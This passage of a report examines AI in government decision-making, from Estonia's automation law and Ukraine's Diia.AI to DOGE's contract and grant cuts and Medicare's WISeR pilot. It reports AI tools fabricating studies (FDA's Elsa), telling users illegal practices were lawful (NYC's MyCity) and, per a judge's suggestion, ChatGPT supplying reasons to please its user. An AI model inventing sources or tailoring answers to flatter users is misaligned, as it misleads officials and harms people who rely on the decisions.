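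### What Estonian software may decide

When an assistant only passes on an application, the agency still makes the decision, though in Estonia that decision may be automated too. In June 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed amendments to the Administrative Procedure Act by 46 to seven, with two abstentions. The amendments create a general framework for decisions that software makes without direct human intervention. Authorities were already automating decisions in several fields, but had no explicit rules on the limits.

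The motor vehicle tax is one of those fields. On 4 June, an official showed the Riigikogu's constitutional committee that a tax notice begins as a database entry with its content, addressee, date and payment deadlines, according to the committee's minutes (Riigikogu, 2026). The notice is valid on that basis. If the taxpayer downloads it, the system creates a file and adds an electronic seal showing which authority it came from. Unlike a digital signature, the seal does not require a person to enter a PIN.

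The Supreme Court had asked for a rule requiring such a seal on every automated decision. The committee's chair worried that a seal from the day of the download might not show when the authority made the decision, which could matter if the law had changed in between. The justice ministry replied that every decision has to state its date anyway, and that falsifying the date is a crime.

#### Discretion and vague terms

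The committee's more important choice was about when an authority would need a special law to automate a decision. The bill originally required one if the decision involved either discretion or an undefined legal concept, meaning a term that needs interpretation. The ministry later considered this too restrictive and proposed keeping the requirement only for discretion. The opposition party Isamaa wanted to ban automation in both cases. The committee adopted the ministry's version by six votes to none, with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's by six to one.

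Fee waivers illustrate the difference. If an office "may" waive a fee, it has discretion, and software can decide only if a special law permits it. If the office "must" waive the fee when payment would cause "undue hardship", it has no discretion once it finds hardship, so the general framework would allow automation. But deciding what counts as undue hardship still requires judgment. A program that made that judgment would be at level 5 in substance, even though Estonian law would treat it more like a level 4 system.

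The ministry's argument is reasonable, because almost every statute contains some vague term and many of these terms have acquired a settled meaning. If a published guideline defined hardship as an income below a certain amount, a ban would force officials to make a comparison that software can make just as well. The risk is that an authority automates a term that has no settled meaning yet. Germany's section 35a is stricter.

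Estonia's amended bill partly compensated by giving applicants and other parties a right to contact a human official and to be heard, and it required authorities to tell them about these rights. In *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026), an opinion on the draft from February, the University of Tartu's law faculty still complained that the ministry's explanation had paid too little attention to fundamental rights.

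### Ukraine's Diia.AI

Diia is the Ukrainian government's platform for public services, with a website and a mobile app. On 1 September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI on the website with one service, an income certificate. The minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called Diia.AI the world's first state-run AI agent that provides services directly in a chat (Kyrychenko, 2025, *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*).

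According to Digital State, a Ukrainian government website, users log in, type a request in ordinary language and receive either advice or the service itself. The certificate arrives in their account and by email.

Behind the chat, the software has to do four things.

1. It establishes who the user is. This should come from the login and never from the text of the chat, or anyone could type a stranger's tax number and receive that person's income history.
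2. The language model works out what the user wants. "I need proof of what I earned for the bank" should lead to an income certificate.
3. Software looks up the person's entries in the state register.
4. It puts the entries into an official document and delivers it.

Only the second step needs a language model, since ordinary programs can do the rest. The ministry advertised a later service by saying that people no longer need to search for it in the menu, which implies that Diia already offered it there. If so, Diia.AI made it easier to ask for a certificate, but software already had the authority to issue one.

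#### Services and use since the launch

RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and received over 6,000 certificates through it, or about three certificates for every 100 users. Most people must have asked it questions, browsed out of curiosity or failed to get what they wanted, and the totals do not distinguish between these. It would help to know how many people asked for a certificate and did not get one.

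New services came more slowly than the government had promised. LIGA's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal* reported that, at the launch, Fedorov expected five more "in the near future". UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine* quoted a promise to expand the list by the end of 2025. The next three arrived on 14 May 2026, when Diia.AI also became available in the mobile app, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation.

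| Service | Start | What Diia.AI does | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income certificate | September 2025 | Delivers the document to the user's account | 4 |
| Residency certificate for an adult | May 2026 | Generates the document within minutes | 4 |
| Residency certificate for a child | May 2026 | Generates the document for a parent | 4 |
| Traffic fines | May 2026 | Sends a notice and a payment link | 1 |

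Although the last service is described as "paying traffic fines," the user still makes the payment. Diia.AI also has a voice mode that lets people check their insurance record or find information about their own business, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Just say your request*. This is useful to people who find typing difficult, but it doesn't give the system any more authority.

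Diia.AI was still in open beta testing in May 2026, even though it issues official documents. It uses Google's Gemini model through Google's cloud platform. The ministry says that personal data does not enter the public Gemini model and stays within Diia's secured perimeter. How reassuring this is depends on what the perimeter covers, particularly whether it includes servers that Google operates.

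### Certificates and benefits

Issuing an income certificate belongs at level 4 because two honest clerks with the same register entries would produce the same document. If the entries are wrong, the certificate will be wrong too, but a clerk who copied them would have made the same mistake.

Even issuing a certificate can be difficult. Suppose a mother has moved with her child to escape a violent former partner, who is still registered as the child's father. If he asks for the child's residency certificate, a program that checks only whether he is a parent would give him the new address. An experienced clerk might notice a court order in the file and withhold the certificate. A program can do the same only if the order is in a register it consults, and somebody has to think of this before the service starts.

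For a benefit, the level depends on the conditions. LIGA's article gives the example of someone with a damaged house who asks Diia.AI about compensation. Explaining how to apply is level 1 work. Deciding how much to pay can require judging how bad the damage is, whether repair makes sense and what the house was worth before. Two competent officials could reach different amounts from the same photographs. A system that set the amount alone would be at level 5, even though the user might see the same chat window as when requesting a certificate.

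Other benefits require almost as little judgment as issuing a certificate. If a birth is in the register and the parents meet fixed conditions, an official has little to decide. Austria already pays family allowance without an application, and it uses this as a model for "no-stop" procedures, in which people receive a benefit without applying. In September 2026, the National Council, the lower house of Austria's parliament, approved a legal basis for these procedures, for chatbots that help people apply, and for fully automated decisions, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026).

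Ukraine wants to do something similar. A ministry official told RBC-Ukraine that when someone writes "I've had a baby", the assistant will suggest the necessary paperwork and offer to apply for the state's package for newborns. The parent would still have to accept the offer. Austria's procedure skips that step, which helps parents who do not know about the benefit. But an error in the register can deprive them of money without anyone noticing. Parents who never had to apply may not know that a payment is missing, so they are less likely to call the office than parents who applied and heard nothing.

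### Wrong answers

People usually ask an assistant because they do not know the answer, so it is hard for them to notice a wrong one. The best-known example is the chatbot for business owners that New York City launched on its MyCity website in October 2023. In March 2024, journalists at The Markup found that it was telling users that illegal practices were allowed. It said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

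Such errors can arise where local law differs from federal law, as it does on vouchers. US federal law generally does not require private landlords to accept them, but New York City's law does. A model that had learned or retrieved only the federal rule would have given the wrong answer for New York. The city's lawyers could have caught this before the launch by writing a few hundred test questions with known answers, especially on points where local and federal law differ.

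The city instead kept the chatbot online with warnings that it could be wrong. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money. The warnings were a poor solution, because a chatbot saves a shopkeeper little if every answer has to be checked with a lawyer, and a city that publishes advice under its own name should expect people to follow it.

#### Who pays for the mistake

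A company is generally responsible for the information its chatbot gives. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its chatbot had misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Governments are often better protected. In 1990 the US Supreme Court ruled against Charles Richmond, a former navy employee who had lost six months of disability payments because a government office gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The Court held that an official's mistake cannot entitle anyone to money that Congress has not authorised. Richmond's advice came from people, and a chatbot's advice would probably not count for more. The rule protects public money by preventing wrong advice from overriding a statute,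 but the person who followed the advice bears the loss.

Courts can be more generous about deadlines, because excusing a late application puts little burden on the state. Ivo Pilving, a judge on Estonia's Supreme Court, described such a case in slides for a talk in Kyiv. A man named Tammer had to submit a psychiatrist's certificate with an application to the police, but long waiting times kept him from getting one before the deadline. The online portal would not accept the application without it. Estonian law requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and give people time to complete them, and the Court excused the delay.

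The majority did not consider the portal's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. The dissent is more convincing, because the right to complete an application later is of little use if the portal will not accept an incomplete one.

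## Chatbots in US federal agencies

Most chatbots in the US federal government are for officials, who use them to translate letters, summarise reports and write first drafts. *GovChat*, a study of chatbots in American government, catalogued deployments at 53 federal agencies.

None of these chatbots has formal authority, but their output can shape what officials decide. In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting team that used an AI tool to pick out regulations to repeal, also used language models to pick out contracts and grants to cancel. Published code and court records show in unusual detail how it did so.

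### The main tools

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, gave its staff a chatbot in March 2025. It built on that chatbot to create USAi, a platform it opened to other agencies that August. FedScoop reports that agencies can use USAi to test competing models, which at launch did not include Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. Agencies pay nothing up front, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). GSA's list of uses for the platform includes connecting a model to an agency's own software, for example to draft purchasing documents.

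The State Department launched StateChat in 2024 for tasks such as translation and questions about department rules. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook*. StateChat ran on Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when President Trump told agencies to cancel their contracts with the company. Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, while Claude's ended in June 2025. StateChat's answers about events between those dates could therefore have got worse after the switch.

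The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched Elsa on 2 June 2025. Elsa can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code for internal databases, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is by far the largest of these platforms. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini that is allowed to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said at the launch that the platform was meant for intelligence and warfighting as well as office work (DefenseScoop, 2025). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, when the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, according to Fortune (2026).

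The Social Security Administration's telephone agent, by contrast, serves the public. It answers common questions on the national 800 number, and callers can try to reach a person by saying "agent". AARP, an organisation for older Americans, reports that automated service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025. These figures do not include how many of the people served by automation had to call again.

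| Tool | Start | Main work | Level on the authority scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's chatbot and USAi | March and August 2025 | Answers, drafts and model testing | 1 to 3 |
| StateChat | 2024 | Translation, answers and some staffing suggestions | 1 to 2 |
| Elsa | June 2025 | Summaries, comparisons and code | 1 to 2 |
| GenAI.mil | December 2025 | Office work and agents that staff build | 1 to 3, higher if an agent can complete official acts |
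| Social Security telephone agent | By July 2025 | Answers to callers | 1 |

#### Shorter waits on the telephone

It is hard to tell how much the telephone agent has reduced waiting times. The Social Security Administration reported an "average speed of answer" of 13.3 minutes for June 2025, but its inspector general found that callers who stayed on hold for a person waited 64.5 minutes on average (Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025)). Frank Bisignano, who heads the agency, had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

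The agency also reassigned at least 1,000 employees to answer phones in the summer of 2025, according to Government Executive's *SSA touts service improvements, but reassignments tell a different story* (2025). By February 2026 the reported average wait had fallen to eight minutes (GovCIO Media's *Inside SSA’s Digital First Strategy to Modernize Services*). The extra staff may account for much of that drop.

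### From answering to acting

In 2026, GenAI.mil moved more clearly than any other federal chatbot from answering questions to carrying out tasks. On 10 March, Google added Agent Designer, which lets military and civilian staff build their own agents for unclassified work (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reports that the agents work independently on tasks a user sets, and that the Pentagon wants to extend them to classified networks later. By late April, staff had built 100,000 agents, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

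That number reflects enthusiasm, but it doesn't measure how many of the agents people still use or what records they can change. The launch included eight ready-made agents for jobs such as summarising meetings, building budgets and checking proposals against the national defence strategy (Particle's *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*). These jobs fit levels 1 to 3. The proposal checks could still have considerable practical influence if officers stop reading proposals that the agent marks as a poor fit.

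Training has not kept up with the number of users. Particle reports that when the platform had 1.2 million users, about 26,000 Pentagon employees had completed AI training, a number equal to about two per cent of users. Officials stress that people must review the output, but people who have not learned how language models fail may not know which errors to look for.

The State Department has similar ambitions. In September 2025 its chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, said the department wanted agents that "take actions for humans" (Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025)). The article quotes an example in which the software tells an employee how much leave is left and then files the leave request in a separate system. The department's published results for 2026 still describe StateChat as a chat tool.

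The FDA announced AI agents for its staff in December 2025. It said the possible uses included managing meetings, reviewing products before they reach the market, and inspections, and that staff could choose whether to use the agents.

### Inventories and "high-impact" uses

The strictest federal rules apply to "high-impact" AI. In memo M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, the White House budget office defined this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an official's signature does not by itself exempt it.

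An agency must test a high-impact system and assess its likely effects before using it. It must then monitor the system, train its operators and make sure that someone can intervene. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision must be able to seek a review or appeal. The agency should also collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a system that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

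In June 2025 a State Department cable announced that StateChat would help pick members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, which evaluate diplomats for promotion (Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025)). StateChat would not judge the candidates, so the department could argue that the chatbot's output is not a "principal" basis for any promotion. But the choice of evaluators can change who gets promoted. If the department only needs people of the right rank and specialty, it could draw names at random from a list of everyone who qualifies, which would be easier to check and defend.

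The memo also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, although the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The combined inventory for 2024 listed 2,133 uses. Agencies marked 351 of them, about 16 per cent, as affecting rights or safety, a category since replaced by "high-impact". The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies grew from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

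Inventories work better for single-purpose software than for general chatbots. StateChat could be a single entry in an inventory whether officials use it to translate a menu or to choose a promotion board. GenAI.mil, which has the most users, is covered by the Pentagon's exemption from the inventories. The public would learn more from a list of the official tasks for which staff rely on each chatbot.

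### The case for the chatbots

Agencies justify these tools mainly by the time they save. The Technology Modernization Fund, which helped pay for StateChat, reports that users save two hours a week on average and that 96 per cent would recommend it to a colleague. The fund projects that they will save nearly two million hours in 2026, worth $94 million.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If all 62,000 users saved two hours a week, they would save about 6.2 million hours over 50 working weeks, three times the projection. The fund also estimates that the most common uses save 20,000 hours a week, or only one million hours a year. Each figure may cover a different group of users or tasks, and readers need to know which to compare them.

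The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates that its chatbot has saved 41,460 hours over more than three million chats by more than 10,000 staff. That is about 50 seconds per chat, or roughly four hours per person in total, an amount that StateChat's users report saving every two weeks.

The CDC's estimate is easier to believe, but neither agency has published a comparison with staff who did the same work without a chatbot. An agency could give a new chatbot to a random half of its offices and measure how long the same tasks take in both groups, including time spent correcting the chatbot's errors.

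Agencies also point out that using the tools is often voluntary and that a person remains responsible for every decision. Voluntary use protects an official who distrusts a chatbot, but less so when a colleague passes on the chatbot's summary without saying where it came from, because the official then relies on the tool without choosing to.

### Elsa's invented studies

In July 2025 CNN reported, based on interviews with six current and former FDA officials, that the agency's generative AI tool, Elsa, had cited studies that do not exist. This is a serious error at an agency that decides which drugs people may buy. Three employees said Elsa had also misrepresented real research. One said, "Anything that you don’t have time to double-check is unreliable" (Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*).

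*FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), published two days after the launch, reported that some other staff found Elsa accurate and helpful in their daily work. Both accounts can be true, since summarizing a document the user supplies is much easier than finding the right studies on a medical question. Futurism reports that Elsa lacked access to documents reviewers would need and could not answer questions about how often a company had applied for approval.

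The FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had said in June that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents because the system forces it to cite sources, according to Regulatory Focus. Citations make an answer easier to check, but the cited document may not support the claim. After the CNN interviews, Walsh accepted that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that staff did not have to use Elsa and were using it for organisational duties. In its launch announcement, however, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols, the plans for testing drugs on people. Whether Elsa's errors matter depends largely on which description is right.

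Checking citations can also use up the time the tool saves. If Elsa saves a reviewer an hour by writing a summary with 20 citations, and each citation takes four minutes to check, checking them all takes 80 minutes, 20 more than Elsa saved. If one of the citations is invented, a reviewer who checks only five at random has a one-in-four chance of catching it.

The FDA has since introduced Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that combines the agency's data. Better access to documents should address one of the staff's complaints. But the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it is unclear to what extent Elsa still invents citations. The firm had also asked whether Elsa must "forget" one company's confidential application before it works on another's.

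### The "munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and pays benefits for former members of the armed forces. In February 2025 President Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE who had no experience in government or health care, started at the VA on 17 March. The next day he finished a first version of an AI tool to review the contracts.

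ProPublica obtained the script and the list of contracts it flagged, and asked half a dozen experts in AI and procurement to assess them. The script used a language model to extract details such as the contract's number and total value, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

For both tasks, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The opening pages of a government contract often contain little about the work. By then, OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA had already paid for.

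#### What the prompt asked

The prompt instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily provide themselves. It did not include an explanation of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. ProPublica found that the model flagged more than 500 contracts as work that staff could do. Lavingia acknowledged that the VA had a hiring freeze at the time.

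The model flagged a contract for internet service at VA offices on the grounds that the service was several steps removed from patient care, but hospitals cannot work without many such services. It also labeled a contract "munchable" even though it had marked every detail of that contract as "not found". The contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The script should have sent a file with no usable information to a person instead of having the model classify it.

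The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37.4 billion in total, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The script could have taken the correct amounts from public databases without using a language model.

Lavingia and other DOGE staff revised the prompt repeatedly. ProPublica found that the clarifications based on earlier errors all addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Correcting only this kind of error is likely to increase the number of contracts the model wrongly flags. The DOGE staff could have had VA staff classify 200 contracts by hand, then used them to count both kinds of error after each revision.

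#### What VA staff did with the list

The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put them at the top of a list that he gave to VA employees. He told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," and said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that VA staff corrected the incorrect values.

A VA spokesperson said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, but employees told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions. In a round of DOGE cuts before Lavingia arrived, some staff had only a few hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited the defence to one sentence of at most 255 characters.

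The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the script's list. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for tools to measure and improve nursing care.

These figures indicate that when ProPublica published its findings in June 2025, the VA had cancelled at least one per cent and at most about 30 per cent of the contracts on the list. The upper figure assumes that every cancelled contract was on the list. Reviewers had therefore rejected most of the recommendations or not yet acted on them, which gives some support to the VA's account. Publishing the cancelled contracts with the reason for each would settle how much the script mattered. ProPublica later reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King had asked the VA's inspector general to investigate.

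### The humanities grants

People had much less chance to correct the AI's output when DOGE cancelled humanities grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) pays for work such as books, archives and historical research. By law, its chair awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities. In early April 2025, DOGE terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million in total.

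Several scholarly associations and grant recipients sued, and Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in May 2026. Her ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

#### Prompt and output

NEH staff had already rated the grants by how closely they related to subjects that Trump's orders targeted, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency, then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason, all in fewer than 120 characters.

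The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published a court exhibit containing 1,162 descriptions that Fox submitted this way. He did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The results were often absurd. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant supporting a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes. Its summary of the project did not mention diversity but included the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to digitise historical books with movable paper flaps, on the ground that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

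McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please the user. It could have done so only if it saw many of the requests in the same conversation. The wording of the question is a simpler explanation. Almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity if nobody defines the term, and an answer limited to a few words leaves no room to express doubt. Fox could have tested this by asking ChatGPT to explain why each grant did not relate to DEI, and counting how often it changed its answer.

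At five minutes each, a person would have needed about 97 hours to write the 1,162 reasons. With ChatGPT, DOGE could quickly produce a spreadsheet that looked as if someone had considered every grant.

#### The overruled objection

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written any of the reasons. He later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate and that some of the reasons made no sense.

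On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant where the stated reason showed no connection to DEI. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They had told him that they were under "pressure from the top", a claim Cavanaugh later admitted was only a tactic to speed things up.

DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the NEH's system. Fox reported on 3 April that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

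The budget office issued memo M-25-21 on the same day. ChatGPT's answers would arguably have counted as high-impact under the memo's definition, because they helped determine whether scholars kept money the government had promised them. The required testing could have exposed the "#DEI" answers before anyone lost a grant, and an appeals process could have corrected some of them afterwards.

#### The ruling and the appeal

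McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment by discriminating against viewpoints, and that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. The NEH's chair held whatever formal authority there was to do so, but DOGE's staff made the decisions and used his name.

The government argued that McDonald made the final decision. It also argued that ChatGPT, not officials, had chosen the grants, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*. These arguments are hard to reconcile, and McMahon rejected both. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* reports that she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Air Canada had similarly suggested in its own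 defence that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes.

The ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI to review grants. DOGE would have faced the same constitutional objections if Fox had picked the grants by hand, and he had also searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality". An official with the legal power to decide could still, for instance, ask a model to find grants with overdue reports and then check each one.

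The plaintiffs learned that ChatGPT had been involved only through a court order. The notices to grant recipients did not mention it, nor did the 27 documents that the government first gave the court as its record of the decision. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the material on ChatGPT.

Kornfield reports in *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* that McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not order immediate payment. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. ACLS told grant recipients to keep filing for reinstatement, because the government must comply with the ruling during the appeal. The case is now before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*).

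## Deciding individual cases: benefits, medical claims and court judgments

Some public bodies have made AI part of their normal procedure for deciding individual cases, unlike DOGE, which improvised when it used ChatGPT to pick humanities grants to cancel. These bodies have rules about which decisions a person must approve. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability, uses AI to review requests for certain treatments. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, and judges in the Chinese city of Shenzhen use it to draft judgments.

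In all three places, a person makes the final decision in at least some cases. Evidence of whether that person affects the result includes how often reviewers reject the software's proposal, how long they spend on each case and how often a higher body reverses them.

### Medicare's WISeR model

*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old who raises cattle in rural Oklahoma. For several years he has driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for an epidural injection to treat back pain. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval in advance. He got the injection on a second trip about a month later, after ten hours of driving across the two trips. The clinic then asked him to come in a third time to fill out a form about how he felt, and he has not gone.

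The new requirement comes from the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a pilot that began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and some back and neck surgery. Traditional Medicare had rarely required prior authorization (approval in advance), though Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative, use it widely.

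One technology company reviews the requests in each state. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set the rules in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). The company's AI may approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. A doctor can also treat the patient without a request and send in the bill, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

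#### How a request moves through the software

In Oklahoma the company is Humata Health. According to slides from its 2026 presentation, *A 2026 Roadmap for Collaborative AI*, its software handles a request like Curry's by extracting the facts from the clinic's documents and comparing them with Medicare's coverage rules. If it finds that the request meets the rules, it approves the request and produces the letter with no human involvement, in four to five minutes on average.

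If the software does not approve the request, it writes a cover sheet explaining how the rules apply, with page references to the patient's file. A nurse at Highmark, a health insurer that works with Humata, reads the cover sheet and the key documents and can find that the request does meet the rules. Otherwise a Highmark doctor makes the final decision, and Curry's own doctor can ask to discuss a refusal with a doctor there.

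Bair (2026) argues in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* that "AI-assisted" is the best description of WISeR. The term fits refusals, where the software works at level 2 or 3 on the authority scale, better than it fits automatic approvals. Checking that a file contains a required scan is routine, so an automatic approval based on that check would be level 4. Deciding from a doctor's notes whether an earlier injection helped enough to justify another takes some judgement, and software that does this alone is close to level 5.

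#### Who makes the decision

Medicare's regional claims contractors, which are private insurers, formally decide whether Medicare pays, not the AI or the technology company. But *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the contractor denies a claim if the technology company refused the request, and generally pays it if the company approved. GAO concluded that the arrangement "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies (quoted in Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*).

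Patients can still appeal when a claim is denied, but not when a request is refused, because a refusal is not yet a payment decision. Curry's clinic could resubmit the request as often as it liked. To appeal formally, it would have to warn him that Medicare would probably not pay, give him the injection anyway, and wait for the contractor to deny the claim. Few patients facing a costly operation can risk having to pay for it themselves.

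#### The payment formula

CMS pays each technology company a share of the money that Medicare saves through the company's refusals. To calculate the savings, CMS counts the refusals that no later approval or appeal has reversed and multiplies that number by the average claim for that treatment in the region. It then deducts the percentage of such claims that Medicare's contractors used to deny.

The application document does not give the company's share, so this example assumes 10 per cent. A company receives 1,000 requests for a treatment with an average claim of $1,000 and refuses 200. Doctors get 60 refusals reversed, which leaves 140. If the contractors used to deny 3 per cent of these claims, the saving is 140 × $1,000 × 0.97 = $135,800, and the company gets $13,580. The company therefore earns $97 for each refusal that stands and nothing for approvals.

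A refusal can last because it was right or because the doctor gave up. CMS tries to discourage wrong refusals by taking back the company's payment after a successful appeal and by counting only one refusal per patient, treatment and provider in 120 days. It also pays companies less if they have low quality scores, which reflect speed and accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, found that a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the example, a 10 per cent cut would cost the company $1,358, which it could recover with 16 more lasting refusals.

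Refusing a request also costs the company money because a clinician has to read the file, while the AI can approve a request for almost nothing. If the nurse and the doctor together cost $100 per case, the company would lose money by refusing a $1,000 treatment. Refusing an implant with an average claim of $20,000 would earn it $1,940 before that cost. The incentive to refuse is therefore strongest for expensive treatments, and CMS should concentrate its audits on them.

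#### The case for reviewing the requests

CMS has decent reasons to want some kind of review. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing more, and an unnecessary operation can harm the patient as well as waste money. After CMS introduced prior authorization for five outpatient services, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million in late 2023. An evaluation of a similar programme for routine ambulance transport found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center also believe WISeR could save Medicare money.

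CMS could test whether AI makes the reviews faster without paying the reviewers from the savings. It could instead pay the technology companies a fixed fee per case. Medicare's ordinary contractors also review claims, and CMS pays them for the cost of the work.

The possible savings also vary greatly with the treatment. Skin substitutes for chronic wounds account for much of the spending that WISeR targets, mainly because their prices rose sharply. CMS cut what it pays for them nationwide on the day WISeR began, and expects this to reduce spending on them by nearly 90 per cent in 2026. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, points out that the price cut will probably save far more than the reviews.

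#### Approvals and refusals in 2026

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that in Texas about 62 per cent of prior authorization requests are approved on first submission, and 84 per cent after physician review at Cohere Health, the company responsible for the state. If both figures cover the same requests, about 58 per cent of those not approved at first were approved after review (22 of 38 percentage points).

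This could mean that Cohere's physicians often overrule the AI, which would be good evidence that human review works. It could also mean that doctors sent in a missing document and Cohere's physicians then agreed with them. CMS could tell the two apart by counting how many requests the physicians approved without new documents.

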